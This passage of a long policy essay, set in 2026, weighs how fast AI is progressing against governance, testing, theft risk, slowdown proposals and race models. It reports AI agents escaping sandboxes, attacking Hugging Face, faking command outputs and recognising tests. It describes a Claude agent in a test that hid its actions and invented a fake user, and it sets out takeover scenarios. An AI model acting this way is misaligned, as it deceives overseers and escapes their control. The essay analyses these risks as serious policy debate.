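Amodei also assumes that the misbehaviour will remain while abilities grow. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a good reason to think it doesn't have to, but some of the misbehaviour may come from the same qualities that make models useful. OpenAI describes a model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped at the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. Customers want that persistence on difficult tasks, though it can lead to cheating on impossible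 ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The hopeful reading is right about the harm so far, but Amodei has the stronger case about control. The July attack stayed small partly because Hugging Face acted quickly and partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI's containment had already failed by then. In September its monitoring worked but its automatic shutdown failed, so the company has improved but hasn't yet shown that it can reliably stop a model in time.

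A more capable group of agents might also leave less evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes were crude and easy to spot, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the original records. Still, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". If later agents learn to alter the original records, developers could go a year without finding an incident and not know whether they had fixed the problem or could no longer detect it.

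## Conditions that would make future progress harder to manage

How well companies, courts and governments can manage AI depends on how fast it changes compared with how fast they can act. OpenAI, for example, may or may not be able to improve its monitoring and shutdown systems faster than its models get better at evading them.

### Pace against response time

Suppose a government needs 24 months to draft a rule, pass it and start enforcing it. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about elevenfold if it doubled every seven months, as it did on the older trend, and about a hundredfold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. At the faster pace, officials who began when models could do one-hour tasks would finish when models could do tasks that take a person two and a half working weeks. To keep the growth to elevenfold at that pace, they would have to finish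 in about a year.

The European Union's AI Act has taken much longer than 24 months. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply in August 2026, with an extra year for AI inside products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The dates moved partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. The first of these duties will now apply more than six and a half years after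 the Commission proposed the law. At the latest pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than twentyfold during the 16-month postponement.

The Act is less out of date than these figures make it look, because it mostly regulates what people use AI for. An employer can check a hiring system for bias whether the underlying model can do one-hour tasks or hundred-hour ones. Lawmakers can also move faster on a narrow problem. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and according to the European Commission, the ban started to apply in December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect.

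Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI changing faster than people respond does not always cause harm. Existing restrictions may cover a new ability, or a developer may hold the model back until its safeguards are ready. A slow response is most dangerous when existing restrictions don't cover the new ability and nobody has to delay release until safeguards are ready.

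### Less time to test each model

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic announced at least four models: Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, and Fable 5 in June. Careful testing can take about as long as the gaps between models. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and at the latest pace, the length of tasks the best models can complete would have grown by about 60% in that time. If developers need three months to find and fix a fault, and a new model comes out every two months, at least one more model with the same fault will probably come out before the fix is ready.

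Tests are also getting harder to interpret. In lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano said that models can recognise a test and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A good result may therefore show only that the model recognised the test. Testers have less time, yet they have to design more realistic tests, which takes longer.

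Frequent releases can make testing easier because each model may differ less from the one before. If a company releases six small improvements instead of one large one, much of what testers learned about the last model will still apply to the next. This helps less when developers change how they train a model, or when a model as large as Mythos has new abilities.

### Models that outsiders don't see

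AI companies use their strongest models before anyone else does. If a company used a model for four months before releasing it, at the latest rate of progress its staff would have AI that could do tasks more than twice as long as any public model could. The voluntary US system that Lawfare describes gives officials access up to 30 days before release, so they would have no access under it for the first three months. This matters most for AI research, because a company can use a model it never sells to build the next one.

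Keeping a model inside a company also protects people, because criminals can't rent it and the company can turn it off without letting down customers. But the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, so internal use isn't safe by default. OpenAI now reviews models before its own staff use them. That is the right stage for a review, though including outsiders would make it more reassuring.

Outsiders also see little of the evidence about these models, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without giving away their methods, including how fast algorithms are improving inside each company, how research spending is split between people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Such figures would show roughly how quickly AI was taking over AI research. Publishing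 them could still encourage competitors to hurry, but this risk seems smaller than the risk of governments learning about an acceleration months after it began.

### Relying on AI to check AI

People can't read everything that AI agents write, so they increasingly use other AI systems to check it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that human approval becomes a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Someone who has to approve 500 actions a day has about a minute for each, and will probably accept whatever the automatic checker recommends.

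AI checkers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a system makes 1,000 serious mistakes and a checker misses one in ten, which leaves 100. A second checker with unrelated weaknesses would leave about 10, while a second copy of the first might leave all 100. Companies often build their checkers from models much like the ones being checked, so adding more checkers may help less than it appears to.

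The system under review may also deceive the reviewer. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example that Christiano gave in Toronto, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and invented another user to argue that its request was reasonable. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, compared human supervision of much more intelligent AI to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult.

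*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs OpenAI's strategy from its public statements, gives the case for relying on AI to help with alignment research. The case is that checking this research is much easier than doing it, and that if progress is continuous, developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. A reader replied that this works only while people can still judge the answers, because once AI is smarter than its evaluators, they will have to test it with questions they can't answer themselves. Mathematics is an exception, since a fairly simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. But nobody knows how to write a similar program that checks whether a model is honest.

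### Attack before defence, answers before judgment

AI could also become harder to manage if its abilities improve in the wrong order. Mythos was further ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws than in general ability, and models have done much better at AI research that can be scored quickly than at research that calls for judgment. Safety research often can't be scored as quickly as capability research, because it can take a long time to find out whether a model has become more honest or has only learned to look honest.

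If AI sped up capability research by a factor of 4 and safety research by a factor of 1.5, one year would bring four years of capability progress and 18 months of safety progress. Nobody has measured either speedup for AI research as a whole. The closest evidence is Fable 5's weak result in the small *TASTE* study of safety proposals.

But some defensive work is easy to check. A programmer can confirm that a fix closes a security hole, and Project Glasswing gave selected organisations several weeks to look for such holes before the public had access to a similar model. Uneven progress can also give people more time. As long as AI lacks judgment, companies need people to choose goals and interpret results, and those people can notice when something is going wrong. That protection would disappear if AI gained good judgment soon after it mastered the easily checked work.

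### Fast copying and fierce competition

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back or stop people from removing its safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in hacking ability.

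If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would have been due by about November 2026. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may need about six months to replace their weakened encryption. A government that restricts a closed model may gain only a few months before people can get a similar ability elsewhere.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, a model six months behind can do tasks about 55% as long as the leader can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the figure is only about 30%. Faster progress therefore gives defenders who use the leading models a larger advantage over attackers who use open-weight ones. The most capable unreleased models are even further ahead, and the largest open-weight models need expensive computers. But a dangerous ability remains dangerous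 after better models appear, and a hospital with old software gains little protection if only others have a better model than its attacker.

Competition discourages developers from using the time they have. If a company delays a model to test it, customers and investors may go to a rival that doesn't. Gibbs reports that Christiano described the attitude as "if I don't do this, someone else will" and warned of a race to the bottom. Amodei, who runs one of the competitors, uses the same phrase about commercial incentives.

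Some employees agree. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes his statement and a reply from another researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company can employ many worried people and still hurry, because stopping alone may set it back badly and do little to stop the others.

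Competition doesn't always keep companies from slowing down. OpenAI gave up weeks of training in 2026, and a serious accident can hurt a company more than a late release. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked another company, and stopping after the damage is done would help less if the next failure is harder to reverse.

### Christiano's case for stopping now

Several of these conditions come together in an argument that Christiano made in November 2026, in the Toronto lectures and on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. His argument runs roughly as follows:

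1. AI companies are automating their own research, which could make progress much faster very soon.
2. If this leads to superintelligence, developers will probably lose control of their systems at some point along the way.
3. They will therefore probably need to slow down, perhaps with only a few months' notice.
4. They may be unable to slow down safely if someone else has stolen their models or methods.
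5. They should therefore stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough to let them slow down later.

Christiano's personal judgment, not the output of a model, is that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also judges the chance of an AI takeover in that year to be nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). At full speed, he thinks the chance of a takeover within three years is about 50%. That would be about 21% a year if the risk were constant, but he expects much of it to come later, so the figures are consistent.

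For the second step, he points to how developers train AI. A model rewarded for high scores may learn to get them without doing what people wanted, and the methods for catching this are immature. Patel writes that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises one of his scenarios, in which a swarm of agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself elsewhere. Eventually billions of copies run the infrastructure that governments depend on.

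People might also respond more slowly when they needed to act quickly. Christiano argues that a capable AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people with different goals. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the government was stopping a dangerous machine or abusing its power. This part of the argument is speculative, but people already disagree about whom to believe when officials act on secret information.

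Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. Christiano still accepts that weaker systems come first, but he now thinks the last part of the transition could take only a few months.

#### Why theft matters so much

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he treats it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with better safety methods and the ability to judge risk. Christiano worries that theft would remove this restraint.

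Model theft could take away the time a developer needs to deal with a safety problem. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of its nearest foreign competitor and discovers that it can't control its newest model. It could stop for up to nine months without falling behind. But if the competitor has stolen the model, the company has no lead, and each month it pauses puts it a month behind. The US government would then have to choose between continuing work it considered unsafe and stopping while an adversary carried on. Christiano calls this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome.

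Christiano has some evidence that AI companies' algorithms are easy to steal. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thinks fixing their security would take months, possibly 6 to 12, and that companies should stop improving algorithms in the meantime. He admitted that few people share this view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

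The theft argument is persuasive that a company that wants to be able to stop later needs good security first, since it can't install it overnight. It is less clear that the company would still be ahead after a pause. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind public American ones, so a pause of 6 to 12 months could use up the lead it was supposed to protect. The lead might shrink more slowly than this suggests, because rivals would have fewer new American methods to copy, and a thief would need enough chips to use a stolen model.

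In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead concludes from the short US lead over China that better security in American companies would not be enough without an international agreement. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the lead.

### What might keep more time available

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a group of "responsible" sceptics who accept that AI is improving rapidly but expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and social change to be more gradual. One of their reasons is that the fastest transformation in history is unlikely to happen in any given few years.

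They also point to work that AI can't easily speed up, such as running slow experiments and building factories. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI even after the technical obstacles are gone. In Patel's summary of his discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that can do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Robots that had only just learned such jobs would not soon be able to run a chip factory without help.

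Physical bottlenecks should greatly slow the replacement of builders and nurses, but they would do less to stop an AI from taking over computer networks. An AI that needed physical work done could also pay people to do it or trick them into it. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. The sceptics therefore have a fairly strong case about how the economy will change, but that case is a weaker reason to feel safe.

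Williams sympathises with the sceptics but concedes that none of their arguments is decisive. As a reason for them to be cautious, he cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. One bad miss doesn't discredit every cautious forecast, but a government would be unwise to plan on having decades just because the sceptics might be right.

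### A century of change in a decade

Society could have trouble keeping up even if people never lost control of AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade or less. People would have to make one important decision after another, many of them hard to reverse. The paper's examples include decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, races to claim resources in space, and whether digital minds deserve rights.

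If technology advanced at ten times the usual speed, a government with a four-year term would face 40 years' worth of technological change before the next election. Some activities would speed up much more than others. A company could use AI to draft contracts in minutes, and an army could use it to choose targets in seconds, but a court would still have to hear witnesses and voters would still need time to make up their minds. The slowest institutions are often slow on purpose, so that they hear objections before acting.

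MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't always rely on building a well-behaved superintelligence first and having it solve the other problems, because some of them will arrive before it does and some chances to solve them will have passed by then. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space before any of them can reach those resources alone.

AI could also help institutions keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to offer much better tools for coordination and government, but nothing ensures that institutions will adopt them in a sensible order. A security service may start using AI years before the parliament that is supposed to oversee it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on AI speeding up research across many fields, so it would matter less if AI became excellent at mathematics and programming but only moderately useful elsewhere.

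### Slow progress can also fail

The usual view is that a slower takeoff is safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is especially valuable because researchers can study powerful systems instead of imagining them, governments can respond to real events, and ordinary people can learn what AI does well and badly. Readers objected that a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology.

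Even if takeoff is slow, people might not use the extra time well, because each small step would look much like the last one, which had seemed fine. Suppose each new model brings a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. No single release would look very alarming, but after 50 releases, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. By then, people may also depend on AI so heavily that they don't want to stop.

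#### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described another way things could go wrong slowly. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. This requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor an AI that plots against anyone.

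A general strike would seriously threaten a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If automated firms later supplied 95% of the revenue, the government could ignore the same strike much more easily. Something like this already happens in countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. When people lose economic power, they can also lose political power, because firms that no longer need staff can spend their profits on influencing politicians, who then have less reason to protect everyone else.

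Competition pushes organizations to hand decisions to AI, much as it drives AI developers. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that insists on human decisions may look slow and expensive. Each manager who hands a decision to AI may be acting sensibly, and may even get a better decision. Together, these choices could leave people richer but unable to change the direction of their society.

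Norway is a good reason to doubt that this outcome is inevitable. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the wealth. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that people can hand decisions to AI without losing power for good, since they may keep the right to overrule the system, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

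Total employment has barely changed, so there is little sign of gradual disempowerment in the economic data so far. But those data would give poor warning of it, because employment could stay high for years while people handed over the most important decisions to AI. The process could be slow and smooth, and society could absorb every stage, but it would still fail the test of correctability.

#### Falling behind at a steady speed

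Sienicki and Sienicki use a simple formula to show that safeguards can fall behind without any acceleration. They define a gap

G = C_AI − C_control

where C_AI represents the demands that AI's abilities place on safeguards, and C_control is the ability of people and institutions to meet them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second, even if both grow at a constant rate.

Suppose the demands AI places on safeguards start at 10 and grow by 3 a year, while the safeguards' capacity to meet them starts at 15 and grows by 2 a year. Both reach 25 after five years, and after that the safeguards are inadequate. Neither growth rate ever changes, so anyone watching only for a sudden acceleration would miss the problem.

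This is a way of thinking about the problem rather than a forecast, because nobody has a common scale for AI's abilities and people's control over them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap between the two can still be safe if the original margin was large, and that even a steady gap can be dangerous if the safeguards were never good enough. Control can also fail even if the model doesn't change, for instance when a company connects an existing system to its payments or power supply without testing it there.

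### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

Noah Smith, an economist and newsletter writer, increasingly doubts that the AI safety debate should focus so much on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about recursive self-improvement and whether to slow AI down to prevent it.

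Smith gave one reason in September, when he introduced Naam's article on the weakness of the self-improvement loop. He didn't take a position on who was right, but said that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be so in most. "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike," he wrote, whether or not there was an intelligence explosion in 2027.

Much of what makes AI hard to manage would remain even if Naam were completely right about the intelligence explosion, which supports Smith. Open-weight models spread, companies rely on AI to check AI, and people hand over decisions to AI whether or not AI self-improvement ever becomes self-sustaining. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital needs a sufficiently capable model, and it makes no difference how quickly the model became capable.

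But the date still matters a lot. The 13 years between 2027 and 2040 are nearly enough for the EU to complete two processes as long as the one that began with its 2021 proposal. Better security and independent testing make sense for either date. Christiano's call to immediately stop improving algorithms is much harder to justify if the danger is 13 years away.

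## Attempts to slow or schedule the pace

Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that Christiano thinks should stop improving their algorithms, wants them to continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Both proposals assume that people can set the pace of AI. A company can set its own pace, as OpenAI did when it paused training twice in 2026, but it is far less clear that one company slowing down slows the others much.

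### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier". Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how models are trained as well as how they turn out. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
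2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The other two steps depend on it, since no company will slow down based on a competitor's promise that nobody can check. But giving evaluators access isn't enough if the company can redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

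Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or do much deceiving or hacking, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if spent on alignment. This is a good argument about alignment research, but governments could have used extra time in 2023, and they still need more.

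His competitors sounded sympathetic. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that xAI founder Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down.

### Five principles and a 14-day wait

In a follow-up on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. Under it, the government could block a dangerous model's training, release or use inside the company. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees about the states and liability,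 but considers even the best practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

The newest idea is a speed limit, which would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could make much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

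Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

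Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors don't always punish caution.

### How much time the wait would gain

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's most capable models came out about two months apart. If a new model arrives every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep the company's capabilities researchers one model behind for less than a quarter of the time. A 60-day wait would keep them one model behind all the time, and a 90-day wait would keep them one or two behind. Release dates are only a rough guide, because the wait starts when training ends.

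A model that is only two weeks older isn't much of a handicap. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete grows by about 9% in 14 days, compared with 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the offer is absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says 85 would have been more accurate. If six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, Anthropic's promise would delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström acknowledges that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, but objects that Anthropic won't adopt one unless its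 competitors have to do the same.

Even 84 days may be too generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continued with the previous AI model. Using the same group's modelling, Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In the model, postponing pretraining by six weeks causes only two or three days of delay because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

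These results depend on the assumptions of one group, whose forecasts have changed a lot. But none of the estimates comes near the extra year or two that Amodei was aiming for. The wait may be more useful for testing. Anthropic's commitment covers only research meant to improve capabilities, so its safety researchers can use a new model two weeks before their colleagues. Extra weeks of pretraining delay are also worth more than the estimated two or three days if the company uses them to make its models harder to steal.

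A law would also have to define when a new model begins to exist, because developers save many slightly different versions, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact version. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. It could still train the next version during that time, because blocking that too would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

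### What a rule should target

Arvind Narayanan has suggested that fully closed loops of self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people taking part, are a better target for rules than thresholds of computation or capability. A computation threshold goes out of date quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company can match last year's regulated model with a third of the computation and stay below the threshold. Reasonable methods can give different answers about whether a company has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic found with its own.

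A ban on closed loops would target the process most likely to cause runaway progress and leave most ordinary uses of AI alone. Amodei also thinks it would be dangerous for any company to close the loop. But a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed and claim that the loop was still open. The ban might also come too late to affect much of the acceleration, since METR found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast with people still in charge. A waiting period is cruder, but it applies before the loop closes, and an embedded evaluator could check compliance from records of which models the researchers used.

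### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. In its June 2026 executive order, for example, the US government only asks companies for early access to their leading models. At the time, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

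On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

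The US also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. It also works only if the caller knows what happened, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Britain's plan is still a proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles before a separate British law.

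None of these four measures legally requires a company to slow down. Governments do have binding powers, such as the EU's AI Act and the export controls the US used in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But these powers cover who may use a model and how, and don't limit how fast its developer may build the next one.

### Why companies race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a situation that voluntary measures do not address. Three companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Each chooses what fraction of its computation to use for making AI more capable.

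For example, suppose three companies are each worth $100 billion, and one of them can speed up in a way that adds a 1% chance of all three losing everything. The average loss is $3 billion, but the company that speeds up bears only $1 billion of it. If its better chance of winning the prize is worth $2 billion, it will go ahead. When all three do the same, their chances of winning return to what they were, and everyone is in more danger.

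In Gan's model, companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its competitors slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less. This partly supports Anthropic's refusal to adopt a long wait alone, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. The Accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before. Its audits could lead companies to work more on safety, but even if every company used a quarter of its computation for safety, the risk would still be about 54%.

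Halving the share of computation that goes to capability research would extend the 18 months to only about 22, because the companies keep adding chips. A seemingly strict speed limit may therefore gain little time unless it tightens as computing power grows.

In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. But Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign competitors would read the results too.

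The exact figures aren't very reliable. The 18 months and the 75% come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that safety effort stays fixed and that the danger ends once the most advanced AI arrives. It also leaves out the benefits of AI to customers. Gan didn't measure how strongly companies respond to the prize, but chose a strength that makes them spend half their computation on capability research, so the model can't prove that competition is the main reason for their speed. The general point is more reliable because it depends only on a prize for being early and a danger that falls partly on others.

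### Rivals abroad, and the case for a full pause

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits people would lose. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, some people would die because of a delay of a year or two. Those deaths are a strong objection to an open-ended pause, but a weaker one to a short delay that substantially lowers the risk of a disaster in which everyone might lose those benefits.

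Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that if the US paused and China didn't, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. Amodei wants to slow China with export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), while seeking some cooperation on safety. These aims conflict somewhat, because the restrictions give China less reason to trust the US. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a coalition of democracies can't manage risks on this scale alone, and calls for a United Nations process on verification.

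Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the competition with China. His group wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Häggström goes further and wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Scott Alexander has argued against this position, and Mowshowitz has criticised Alexander's argument.

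Which side is right depends partly on how fast a rival would catch up. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the second-placed country is six months behind and advances both by its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. If the leader stops, the rival catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how much of the rival's progress comes from copying, relative to its own research, when the leader stops. If δ is 13% and u is 3.9, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. The US could therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests, if China depends on copying as heavily as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured whether it does.

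In the model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a pause by both countries cuts it to 27%. This is a serious challenge to the claim that stopping alone achieves nothing. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without giving up its lead. Some gentler rules, including a delay before using new models for research, make the leader safer but raise the worldwide risk, because they slow the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up and have very capable AI too.

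### An agreement with a time limit

Suppose both countries agree to pause, but each can secretly break the agreement. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. An inspector who takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but a year later would discover it only after the rival had caught up.

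Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if it gets caught and the race resumes. With a 32% chance of getting caught in time, a cheat can expect

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

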